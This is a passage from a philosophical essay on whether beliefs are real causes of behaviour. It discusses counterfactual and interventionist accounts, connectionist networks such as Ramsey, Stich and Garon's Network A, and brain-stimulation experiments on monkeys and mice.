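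Eliminativists face an odder problem, because Lewis assumes that no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself. If nobody has beliefs, the nearest world in which the woman doesn't believe that the café is open is the actual world, where she went out for coffee. So the counterfactual "had she not believed it was open, she would have stayed in" is false. An eliminativist who wants to keep what is useful in it must restate it without mentioning beliefs, for example as "had someone told her it was shut, she would have stayed in". Neither side can offer the original counterfactual as neutral evidence, because they will assess it at different worlds.

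### Changing the belief from outside

James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation starts from experiments. As Eronen summarises it, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, while everything not on the causal path between them stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the idea to older theories that gave a central place to free human action. Woodward's interventions need not involve people, so a gust of wind that turned the café's sign round to "closed" could count as one.

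The friend's false phone call counts as an intervention on the belief only if it alone changes what she believes about the café. The call must not affect the walk directly, as it would if she stayed in to chat. It must also not be correlated with another cause of her staying in, as it would be if the friend rang only when it was raining.

To get an answer from this account, we have to specify the variable's possible values and how to change it from one to another. "Not believing that the café is open" is too vague to be a value. "Believing that it is shut" is better, and the phone call can produce that belief. The call also deals well with holism, because the woman can revise her other beliefs in the usual way when she hears the news. She might decide, for instance, that the lights were on for the cleaners. This seems closer to what the friend meant than a miracle that deletes one belief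 and leaves her memory of the lights intact.

Eronen argues that psychologists already intervene on beliefs. In misinformation experiments, people watch an event and later receive misleading information about it. They might see a pickpocket in a black hat, hear that the hat was red, and later report a red hat. Eronen thinks the experimenters changed what people said by changing a belief. An eliminativist can reply that the experimenters controlled the words people heard and recorded the words they spoke, and that the dispute is about whether there was a belief in between. This reply seems fair, since the experiments show that the behaviour-level counterfactuals are reliable, which eliminativists never had to deny.

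If the woman's belief depends on the state of her brain, nobody can change the belief while holding every neuron fixed. Eronen therefore adopts a revised definition, which lets the underlying physical variables change along with the belief. At least one of them must change, but it can be a different one each time. This is how we can use the account to learn about the walk without learning about neurons. It is also why some philosophers think the belief can be a better candidate for the cause than any particular neural state. For a brain-level answer, an experimenter has to change the neurons and know what the change did to the belief.

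### Why temperature is not a fiction

If air sealed in a rigid steel bottle at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, had been at 330 kelvin instead, its pressure would have been about 10 per cent higher. This is because the pressure of a gas at fixed volume is very nearly proportional to its absolute temperature. The counterfactual is perfectly good, but we can't infer from it where any single molecule would have been. A vast number of molecular arrangements are compatible with a temperature of 330 kelvin, and the gas law doesn't determine which of them the air would have had.

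The other difficulties have close parallels too. Nobody can change only the air's temperature, since raising it also raises the speed of sound in the air. The counterfactual also holds only if the bottle doesn't leak.

Premise 4 implies that temperature is only shorthand for the readings on pressure gauges. That is wrong, because the temperature of the air is a real property of what is inside the bottle, and raising it raises the pressure. So an explanation can describe an inner cause without settling its details, and the shorthand argument fails as it stands.

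An eliminativist has a good reply, which is that nobody can connect beliefs to neurons the way physicists connect temperature to molecules. For a simple gas in equilibrium, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Given a detailed change to the molecules, a physicist can work out whether the average has gone up and then predict the pressure. She can also say when this method will fail, for example just after an explosion, when different parts of the gas are moving in different ways. But given a list of what every neuron in the woman's head is doing, no one knows how to calculate whether she believes the café is open.

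This difference is real, but it concerns what people know. Around 1700, Guillaume Amontons measured how the pressure of air rises with heat, more than a century before physicists generally accepted that heat is molecular motion. His counterfactuals were already about temperature. Anyone who told him that temperature did not exist, because he couldn't translate it into molecular terms, would have been wrong.

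Scientists also don't always wait for a translation into lower-level terms. Eronen compares beliefs with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern in the difference between low pressure around Iceland and high pressure around the Azores. Its relation to the movements of individual particles is hopelessly complicated, yet climate scientists treat it as real and use it to explain changes in climate. Eronen thinks they are justified because the oscillation is *robust*, meaning that independent measurements and models all detect it. He leaves it as an empirical question whether beliefs are robust in the same way. The comparison helps defenders of belief somewhat less than temperature does, because the oscillation is a pattern in air pressure, which physicists already understand.

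### What the eliminativist has to add

To get from premise 3 to the conclusion that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist needs a further premise. There are two obvious candidates.

One premise the eliminativist could use is that belief-desire counterfactuals are often false. They can't be generally false in daily life, or people who hear that a meeting has moved to Thursday would not turn up on Thursday. The failures would have to appear in less familiar conditions. For example, experimenters might alter someone's brain in a way that should change her belief, judging by everything else she says and does, and find that her choice did not change as folk psychology predicts. The eliminativist can't establish the premise just by pointing out that the counterfactuals are false if nobody has beliefs, since that assumes what she is trying to prove.

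The other candidate is that no stable inner state corresponds to the belief in roughly the way that average molecular energy corresponds to temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong version, on which nothing in a scientific account of cognition has the central properties of beliefs at any level of analysis. Some philosophers have argued for this version by pointing to neural networks that store all their information in the same connections. Because it covers every level of analysis, finding nothing belief-like among individual neurons is not enough to establish it. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that looking for beliefs in the brain's wiring is like looking for a program's symbols in a computer's physical circuitry, where you would not expect to find them even if the program used them.

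This leaves at least four possible verdicts on the friend's explanation.

- *It is a true description.* The woman has an inner state that is her belief, and it helped to cause the walk. Brain-level counterfactuals will follow once somebody can identify the state.
- *It is a useful summary of something real.* She really does believe that the café is open, but that is a matter of a stable pattern in what she does and would do. No separate state in her brain need correspond to the belief.
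- *It is a useful fiction.* She has no beliefs, but people predict her well by pretending that she has. Navigators get good results by pretending that the stars are fixed to a great sphere that turns around the Earth.
- *It is a falsehood.* She has no beliefs, and talking as if she had leads people to expect the wrong things, at least where it matters for science.

Some summaries explain and predict much more than others, as Bennett shows in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, so the word "summarise" at the end of the shorthand argument need not be dismissive. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities. These happen to be all and only the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, but he hates each for a different reason. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" sums up his attitudes correctly, but it doesn't explain any of them or give us any reason to expect him to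 hate the next such city he comes across.

Bennett sets two tests that distinguish belief-desire explanations from lists like this and from simple mechanisms. First, the explanation must bring together behaviour that no single mechanism covers. A thermostat said to "want" the room at 68 degrees fails this test, because one mechanism closes the switch at 66 and opens it at 70. An animal passes if it hunts rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and runs, digs or climbs to get them. Second, the explanation must be of a kind that would have let us predict the behaviour. If an animal has evolved to catch rabbits, or can learn from experience how to catch them, we have some reason to expect it to go after a rabbit in response to a clue we have never seen it use. Bennett thinks passing these tests is enough for explanation, and he deliberately avoids asking whether beliefs are causes.

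The woman seems to pass both tests. She would stay in if she read a notice, took a phone call or saw that the café's windows were dark, and it is hard to believe that one simple mechanism links all of these to what she does with her coat. The friend could also predict what she would do if the news came in a text message, without ever having seen her respond to one. So the explanation is a much better summary than the one about Joe's cities.

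But the navigators' sphere also allows new predictions, such as where a star will rise tonight as seen from an island nobody has visited. The pattern in the stars' apparent movements is real even though the sphere doesn't exist. Someone who thinks beliefs are a useful fiction can likewise say that the pattern in the woman's behaviour is real, but that a belief would have to be something more than the pattern, and there is nothing more. An opponent of this view will answer that believing something is just fitting the pattern.

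## Can one belief be singled out as the cause in a neural network?

An eliminativist who says that no inner state corresponds to a belief needs to explain how a brain could hold information without holding beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) offered an explanation in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a small artificial neural network to tell true sentences about animals from false ones, and argued that nothing inside it could be the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like that network, people have no beliefs either.

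### Two reasons for one trip

The argument starts from a common-sense assumption about people who have two reasons to do the same thing. Alice wants to send some e-mails and believes she can send them from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is there. She goes to the office. Either reason could have led her to go, or both together, but people assume there is a fact about which it was. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, even though she might have gone for the e-mails if she had had nothing to say to him.

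People assume the same about inferences. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied only on his belief about the train, without thinking of the hotel.

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for three claims that lie behind these examples.

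- *Beliefs and desires are functionally discrete.* A person can gain or lose one of them and keep the rest. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
- *They are semantically interpretable.* Each has a content, and laws such as Churchland's inference law depend on it.
- *They play a causal role.* They produce behaviour and other attitudes, and one of them can be at work while another, equally relevant, lies idle.

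Most earlier models of memory fit this picture. In a "semantic network" like those Collins and Quillian developed, every stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one proposition without changing the others. She can also ask the network a question, follow the activation as it spreads from node to node, and see that it never reached a particular proposition, such as "Cats have paws".

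### Sixteen sentences about animals

*Connectionist* models consist of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Ramsey and colleagues built one, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. To present a sentence, they switched some input units on (1) and left the others off (0). The first eight units stand for the animal: 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The other eight stand for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111.

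Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output unit, for a total of 68 connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A hidden unit adds up the signals it receives, adds a fixed number (its *bias*), and turns the total into an activation level. The output unit does the same with the signals from the four hidden units. An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false".

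Back-propagation compared the network's output with the right answer and adjusted all the weights and biases slightly to shrink the error. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Network B went through the same training with one extra sentence, "Fish have eggs".

| Property | Code | Trained as true of | Trained as false of |
|---|---|---|---|
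| fur | 00001111 | dogs, cats | |
| paws | 00110011 | dogs, cats | |
| fleas | 00111111 | dogs, cats | fish |
| legs | 00111100 | dogs | fish |
| scales | 00110000 | fish | dogs |
| fins | 00001100 | fish | dogs, cats |
| gills | 00000011 | fish | cats |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | fish | |

Network A gives the right answer about dogs and fur, so in some sense it stores that information. But it uses the same few numbers to store every other proposition. The four units that are on for "fur" are also on for "fleas", so every connection that carries a signal for "Dogs have fur" also carries one for "Dogs have fleas". Cutting one of those connections to remove the fact about fur could therefore damage the fact about fleas. In a semantic network, we can ask whether a particular stored proposition had any effect on a particular occasion. Ramsey and colleagues say this question makes no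 sense for Network A, because information about every proposition is spread over the whole network, and much of the network takes part in every answer.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon use Network B to illustrate their claim that no single belief can be picked out in a network. It stores one more proposition than Network A, that fish have eggs, but its weights differ from Network A's throughout, and none of the differences is that belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks because back-propagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sentences can also differ throughout. Training the finished Network A on the proposition that fish have eggs would be a better way to find out what adding it changes.

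The sentences are also an odd choice for testing whether a network stores facts separately, because a single rule covers all 17. Fish have the properties whose codes contain two or three ones, and dogs and cats have the properties whose codes contain four or more. A network that had learned this rule would answer every question correctly without storing anything about dogs and fur in particular. Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither sentence was in its training. The rule predicts both results, but they don't prove that the network had learned it. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train don't follow from any such rule, so a network that stored them might be less likely to combine them.

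### Could the beliefs be hidden?

Network A may store each proposition separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of one sentence across a computer's memory, where someone looking at the memory addresses would struggle to find it. A programmer who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They think their critics must show that one is likely.

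Some critics proposed that a belief might be a pattern of activation in the network's hidden units, such as the levels of 21, 75, 73 and 12 that the four units take when the input is "Dogs have fur". But beliefs last longer than these patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network like this has at most one activation pattern at a time.

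The belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce that pattern when it receives that input. A disposition lasts even when it isn't being exercised, as a sugar cube stays soluble while dry. But the same weights give Network A all its dispositions at once, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one of them helped to produce an answer while another did not. If Clouseau's memory were like this, nothing would make it true that he relied on his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel.

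They also complain that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. This is the familiar worry that one belief might be realized very differently in different heads. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, replies that talk of beliefs may usefully group physically varied mechanisms even if it picks out no discrete inner states.

### If Clouseau had not known about the train

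Andy Clark also tried to show how individual beliefs could be causes in a network with no separate parts for them. He called his position "dog-legged realism", and Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), sets it out before attacking it. We first establish that something can have beliefs, which for Clark requires at least that it grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. We then identify which beliefs caused an action by asking whether the agent would have acted without them. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled if he hadn't seen the crash, but he would still have dialled if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, his belief about the crash was a cause and his belief about cats was not, regardless of what his neurons were doing.

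Stich replies with a case in which Clouseau distrusts the butler solely because of his belief about the train. Without that belief, Clouseau might have remembered that the hotel was closed, so quite possibly he still would not have trusted the butler. Clark's counterfactual would then be false even though the belief about the train was the cause. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that would each support the same conclusion.

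This is the same problem as Billy and Suzy's rocks. Clark's test distinguishes the crash from the cats, but not two beliefs that are each enough for the same result. We can distinguish those with a more careful counterfactual, in which we keep the belief about the hotel exactly as active or idle as it really was, remove the belief about the train, and ask whether Clouseau would still have concluded that the butler was lying. He would not have if he had relied only on the train belief, but he would have if he had relied only on the hotel belief. Repeating the test with the two beliefs swapped also identifies the case where he used both, because removing either one alone would then have left his conclusion unchanged.

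But this repair only helps if we can already say what it means for a stored belief to be idle. We can watch which rock reaches the bottle, but there seems to be nothing comparable to watch in Network A. A philosopher who keeps the hotel belief "idle" in his counterfactual has therefore assumed that a single belief in the network can be idle, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon deny.

### Taking one fact out of a shared network

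Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, try to show that the distinction makes sense. They think the argument against it assumes that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then so is every other representation encoded in them. They claim to have a concrete counterexample, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread over the network. The example supports a counterfactual about what the network would have done with one representation gone and the others still in place.

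Network A allows something similar. Its ninth and tenth input units are on for "eggs" and off for every other property, so we can add the proposition that fish have eggs without retraining the network. We copy the weights from the fourteenth input unit onto the ninth and set the weights from the tenth to zero. The hidden units then receive the same totals for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have fins", so the output is "true". The other 16 answers cannot change, because the ninth and tenth units are off for all of them. When the question is about fur, the eight connections we altered carry no signal, so the information about eggs is in a clear sense idle.

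This result gives little support to belief, though. We have really added an instruction to treat eggs like fins, and it works only because eight connections happen to serve "eggs" and nothing else. The information about fur and the information about fleas still share their connections. A convincing counterexample would have to get separate contributions from shared connections, and anyone who offers one should expect the objection that the contributions are not really separate or the connections not really shared.

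Deleting beliefs one at a time doesn't settle which belief was the cause in Clouseau's case either. If he loses his belief about the train, he still has his belief about the hotel, and vice versa. Propositional modularity includes both the ability to lose a single belief and the possibility that the belief plays no causal role on a given occasion, and a network could have the first feature without the second.

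### Does common sense care how beliefs are stored?

Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, with the single reservation that, because of holism, nobody loses precisely one belief. But she denies that a belief needs its own separate part of the network to be a separate cause. On her "minimalist" view, folk psychology describes beliefs as inner states with contents, typical causes and typical effects, and leaves open how the brain realizes them.

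She argues that a distributed representation could still have effects even if connectionist theory had no use for it. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists rightly say that the gene causes the disease, although the complicated chemical structure that realizes it is of no special interest to chemical theory. The example is slightly unfortunate, because by 1995 biochemists had known for decades exactly what was wrong with the patients' haemoglobin. But her point holds, since no general law of chemistry singles out that gene.

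Her evidence about common sense comes partly from children. By the age of six or seven, they are good at explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but they show no sign of having a view about how a mind stores beliefs. Bogdan defends a similar position in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. He allows that folk psychology needs some machinery that implements separate beliefs, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money, but it doesn't follow that the machinery itself must divide into separate beliefs.

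Subotić (2021), in *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma*, an article on folk psychology and present-day connectionism, is unconvinced by Egan's appeal to children. She says the heart works as it does even though most people have no accurate idea how. This seems to miss Egan's point. Egan uses the children to find out what folk psychology claims, and if it makes no claim about how beliefs are stored, it can't be wrong about that.

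Still, according to folk psychology, Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both, and Egan proposes no new counterfactual to explain what makes this true. A geneticist can follow a gene through a family and see who falls ill, but the nearest equivalent for Clouseau is the rest of his behaviour. If he tells the sergeant to check the railway timetable, he was probably thinking about the train. That is decent evidence, but only evidence, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers show how easily people cite the wrong cause. Egan does suggest that a belief in use might depend on the current activation pattern, whereas a stored belief depends on the weights. If she is right, there should be something to look for in the network's activations.

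Daniel Dennett's defence of belief avoids the difficulty by not treating beliefs as separate inner causes. Stich concedes that if a view like this is correct, no discovery about the mechanisms behind behaviour could show that people have no beliefs, as long as they behave in the right way. But Dennett's view relies only on counterfactuals about behaviour, which cannot be used to distinguish Clouseau's two beliefs if he would say and do the same things whichever one he used.

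### Networks with a memory

Signals in Network A flow only from input to output, and the network processes each question independently. In the 1990s researchers turned to *recurrent* networks, which feed the activation of the hidden units back in with the next input, so that what the network has just processed affects what it does next. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add gates that control what a memory cell takes in, keeps and releases. Subotić thinks the argument still holds for networks like these.

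She discusses two networks. One, built by Wen and Young, produces sentences for conversations about finding a restaurant or hotel, or buying a laptop or television, and human judges found its sentences more natural and informative than those of rival systems. The other classified people's mental states with 97.5% accuracy from recordings of their brains' electrical activity. The descriptions of how these networks work do not mention beliefs or desires. She concludes that connectionist science does not need folk psychology as a theory, although historians may keep using it as a helpful way of talking. A historian explaining why Cato ended every speech by calling for the destruction of Carthage should talk about what Cato wanted rather than about his neurons.

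This is rather weak support. Engineers can describe how a calculator works without mentioning addition, but it still adds. Neither network was a model of how people remember facts, and neither study tested whether two stored facts could have separate effects. The much larger language models of recent years are better for testing this because researchers can directly change their internal activity.

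Recurrence may help defenders of belief. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that folk psychology requires only a modest discreteness, in which the belief at work is a current activation pattern and the idle one is only a disposition to produce a pattern. Network A goes straight from question to answer, with no intermediate thought, but a recurrent network passes through a series of patterns. If one of them reliably meant that the train was out of service and appeared just before the conclusion about the butler, while no pattern about the hotel did, an observer would have good reason to say that the train belief caused the conclusion. She could test this by blocking the train pattern and preventing the hotel pattern from taking its place.

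Subotić rejects Horgan and Tienson's proposal, drawing on a later paper by Ramsey. The same weights carry traces of many different states and affect every step of the processing, so she sees no way to say that some of those states played no part in it. This is a good objection to treating the stored weights as a set of inactive beliefs, but a weaker one to the claim that only one of the two thoughts occurred to Clouseau. That claim may be all people ordinarily mean when they say he relied on his belief about the train.

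### What the argument assumes about people

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that if a certain kind of connectionist model is right about human memory, then eliminativism about beliefs is right too. The model must spread its information widely, its hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols, and it must be a theory of remembering and reasoning themselves, not merely of the hardware on which a more traditional memory runs. They don't claim to have shown that there are no beliefs, and they say it is too early to tell whether such models will succeed. They add that someone who finds eliminativism absurd can use their argument as a reason to reject the models.

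Some critics of the models, including Daniel Dennett, had already suspected that a method that works for 16 sentences would not work for hundreds of thousands. A stronger objection is that people can easily learn one fact at a time. If someone tells Henry that the car keys are in the refrigerator, he remembers it, whereas Network A would ordinarily need a good deal of retraining to take in a new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues say that connectionists have something to offer in reply to each objection. They don't need to win these disputes, because their claim is a conditional, which is true even if its "if" part is false, but an eliminativist does. The woman on her way to the café can learn from one phone call that it is shut and still keep nearly all her other beliefs. A model of memory that can't do the same does not yet give us a reason to think that she has no beliefs.

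## What happens when experimenters change the brain states behind a choice?

Rosenberg thinks eliminativists no longer need to argue from small artificial networks. In his view, neuroscientists now know how real brains store and use the information that people mistake for beliefs. His main example is how a rat keeps track of where it is.

### Reading a rat's next turn

The research he has in mind began in the 1950s with a patient known as H.M., who could form few new memories of facts and events after an operation destroyed his hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. John O'Keefe later found *place cells* in the hippocampus of rats. Each fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. May-Britt and Edvard Moser found *grid cells* in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points across the floor. Other cells there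 respond to the rat's direction and speed.

According to Rosenberg, the place cells combine these signals by a simple algorithm, so a neuroscientist can tell where the rat is by checking which place cells are firing. The prefrontal cortex stores the same firing sequences, sped up about a hundred times, and she can predict which path the rat will choose by looking at the patterns that return from there to the hippocampus. He says that only the order and strength of the firing matter, and that no cell has to be about anything. The cells do for the rat what beliefs are supposed to do, "without being anything like beliefs". Human brains contain the same types of neurons in a similar arrangement, so he concludes that people have no beliefs either.

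Rosenberg adds that the neuroscientist can make these predictions without knowing anything about the rat's past, but she needs to know at least some of it. Place cells form a largely different map for each environment, so she first has to watch the rat run around and note where it is when each cell fires. Otherwise she couldn't use the firing to predict where the rat was going. An electrical description also doesn't by itself rule out beliefs, just as describing a calculator's circuits doesn't rule out that it adds.

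A recording can show that a cell fires when a rat is in a certain place, but not that the firing makes the rat turn left. To test whether it does, experimenters have to change the firing and see what the rat does.

### Adding motion to what a monkey sees

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on monkeys that had learned to judge which way a patch of dots was moving. Some of the dots drifted together, say upwards, while the rest jumped about at random. The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while the dots were on the screen. Then two lights came on, one for each possible direction, and the monkey earned a drink by looking at the correct one.

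The experimenters worked in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neurons that respond best to the same direction sit together in columns. The experimenters lowered an electrode into one column, found the direction its neurons responded to most strongly, and had the monkey choose between that direction and the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they passed a small current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

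Suppose the column responds most strongly to upward motion, and the current makes the monkey believe that the dots are moving up. The monkey wants a drink, and it has learned that looking at the "up" light earns one when the dots move up. By Churchland's action law, it should choose that light more often, even on some trials when the dots are moving down.

The experimenters stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a statistically significant effect at 30 of them. At 29 of those 30, the monkey's choices shifted towards the column's preferred direction. In one experiment, the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots drift that way, and in another, an extra 20.1%. These shifts are large, given that in one recording session a monkey needed only about 6% of the dots to drift together to answer correctly 82% of the time.

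Newsome and colleagues think it very unlikely that the current just pushed the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights, partly because the eye movements varied widely from site to site and had no fixed connection with any direction of motion. The effect also shrank greatly or disappeared when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, whereas a current that simply moved the eyes should have worked wherever the dots were.

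The current probably changed how the dots looked to the monkey, but how something looks can differ from what the viewer believes. A stick in water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. A defender of belief-desire explanation therefore also has to assume that the monkey believed what it saw, though it had no obvious reason not to.

### A danger that was never there

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, tried to change what mice remembered. They used genetically modified mice in which neurons active during a chosen period started making a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocked this labelling, so the experimenters could start and stop it by changing the diet.

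The experimenters let each mouse explore a box, A, while the labelling was on. The next day, with the labelling off, they put the mouse in a different box, B, and shocked its feet. At the same time, they shone light into its dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, to reactivate the cells that had been active in A. Over the next two days, they put the mouse back in A and in a new box, C. It had never been shocked in either.

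If the light made the mouse remember A during the shocks, the mouse might come to believe that A was dangerous, and it should then be afraid in A but not in C. After the shocks, the mice froze far more in A than they had before, but no more than usual in C. Mice without the light-sensitive protein did not show this fear of A. In another version, the mice explored both A and C before the shocks and again froze only in A. When the experimenters instead labelled the cells that had been active in C, the mice froze in C and not in A.

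Freezing might be little more than a reflex, but a belief ought to affect other behaviour too. In another group of mice, the experimenters labelled the cells that were active in one chamber, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice elsewhere. When the mice could move freely between that chamber and a second one, they spent more of their time in the second. Avoiding the first chamber is a different response from freezing to the same supposed danger, and it is what one would expect if the mice believed the danger was there.

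*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, includes a study in which experimenters suppressed labelled dentate gyrus cells while mice were recalling a genuine fear memory. The mice showed less fear. So silencing cells like these can reduce fear of a place, just as activating them can produce it.

### Licking in the wrong place

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, tested the cells that Rosenberg's argument is about. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone near the far end and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times anywhere else, the trial ended in failure.

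The experimenters first recorded several hundred neurons in each session to identify the place cells and where on the track each one fired. They then used light to activate the cells that fired in the reward zone when the mouse was about halfway along the track. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded.

If a mouse thinks it is in the reward zone and wants sugar water, it should lick. When experimenters stimulated place cells for the reward zone, across 12 sessions with eight mice, the mice licked more than before at the point of stimulation. Activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells had no such effect. The experimenters also stimulated place cells for the start of the track. If this makes a mouse think it still has a long way to go, it should run past the reward zone, and the mice did spend more time beyond it than before.

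The belief-desire explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly. A mouse that thought it had arrived should have stopped as well as licked, but Robinson and colleagues found no significant change in average running speed over the stretch where the mice were stimulated. They did find more sudden slowing there in the early trials. Perhaps the mouse was getting conflicting information, since the virtual walls still looked like those in the middle of the track. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also the kind of after-the-fact repair that made Churchland suspicious of folk psychology.

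Still, in all three experiments, the belief-desire predictions mostly held when experimenters changed an animal's neurons instead of what it saw. Once neuroscientists knew which cells went with upward motion, box A or the reward zone, they could change those cells and predict behaviour much as if they had changed a belief. This is a difficulty for the view that beliefs are like Rorty's demons.

An eliminativist can offer the simpler rule that activating the cells that normally fire in a situation produces the behaviour that normally goes with it. This rule explains the monkey's eye movements and the mouse's licking without mentioning beliefs. It doesn't explain the fear of box A, since the mice had explored A calmly the first time. But the eliminativist can add that whatever brain cells are active during a shock become a trigger for fear, as psychologists have known since Pavlov.

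The two accounts predict different behavior when an animal's desires change. Suppose a mouse has already drunk as much sugar water as it wants. If activating the reward-zone cells only makes it think it is in the reward zone, it should have little reason to lick, but if the cells are a learned trigger for licking, it should lick anyway. Robinson and colleagues changed where the mice seemed to think they were, but not how thirsty they were. So their result is consistent with a belief but does not rule out a learned trigger.

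### Where belief and desire give no answer

Many other results from these experiments are neither successes nor failures for folk psychology, because nobody could have derived a prediction from what the animal believed and wanted.

In one MT experiment, Newsome and colleagues biased a monkey's choices in opposite directions by stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart. To predict this effect, they had to know how MT's columns of neurons were arranged. In other work, they destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. This made a monkey three to eight times worse at judging motion on the opposite side of its visual field, but no worse at detecting faint stationary stripes there. With daily practice, it recovered within a week.

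When Ramirez and colleagues repeated their procedure in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, the mice neither froze in box A nor avoided the labelled chamber. It is hard to see why the region should matter if we say only that light "reactivates the memory of A". Part of the reason may be that the cells activated by A and C overlapped by only about 1% in the dentate gyrus, but by about 30% in CA1. The experimenters also suspect that CA1 relies more on the timing of the firing, which a flashing light would not reproduce.

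An earlier team had reactivated labelled cells across the whole forebrain, over a much longer period. Their mice formed a hybrid memory that they could recall only when features of both boxes were present. The two teams got quite different results, although it would be natural to describe both as making a mouse remember one place while it was learning to fear another. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* notes that it is still unclear whether artificial activation gives a memory the same content as natural recall. If it doesn't, the experimenters' description of what the mouse remembered was partly a guess.

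In another case, memory lasted longer than behaviour suggested. Infant mice can learn to fear a box they have already explored, but once they reach the age at which they forget their infancy, a shock no longer has this effect. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes an experiment on mice whose cells were labelled at 17 days old. The experimenters reactivated these cells at 63 days, while giving shocks in a different box. The mice then became afraid of the box from their infancy. Ordinary people distinguish losing a memory from being unable to reach it, but they would have had no way to tell which had happened here.

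Some of what folk psychology leaves out isn't about neurons. In Ramirez's experiment, mice that received light during the shocks were less afraid of box B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that received no light. The experimenters explain this with an updated version of the Rescorla-Wagner model, a mathematical theory of learning in which cues compete to become associated with the same event. Psychologists developed the original model by observing animal behavior, and it has no terms for beliefs or brain cells.

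Robinson and colleagues also found that after they stopped activating the reward-zone cells, the mice licked less in the real reward zone than they had before the stimulation. Many place cells, including cells that had not responded to the light, had changed where they fired, and the map as a whole had shifted towards the middle of the track. One could explain the reduced licking by saying that the mice had become unsure where the sugar water was. But one could just as easily have predicted that they would now expect it halfway along the track, and they did not keep licking there.

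Folk psychology also doesn't specify where in the brain an expectation might be. In a task that the International Brain Laboratory runs at several institutions, mice report whether a striped pattern has appeared on the left or the right. In some blocks of trials it appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others only 20%. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) reports that the mice learned these odds and used them to make better decisions. This is easy to predict, because a mouse that expects the pattern on the left should choose left when it is unsure what it saw.

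It would have been much harder to predict that at least 20% to 30% of the brain regions studied, from early visual areas to areas that control movement, encode this expectation. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, the laboratory's brain-wide recordings cover 279 areas in 139 mice. *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a more local pattern in mice that judged tones. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex encoded both the mouse's expectation and its choice, while the auditory cortex encoded the sound regardless of the expectation. But these mice learned which answer brought a better reward, not which was more likely, so the two results may not conflict.

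An expectation spread over a quarter of the brain's regions could still be a single state, much as a rumour can spread across a town and still be one rumour, though an eliminativist might deny this. The more serious difficulty is that both studies recorded activity without changing it. The expectation might survive damage to any one region because so many others carry it. Or one region alone may control what the mouse does, while the rest receive copies that have no effect on its behaviour. A surgeon would need to know which of these brain-level counterfactuals is true, and "the mouse expects it on the left" doesn't help to choose between them.

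### Wanting without liking

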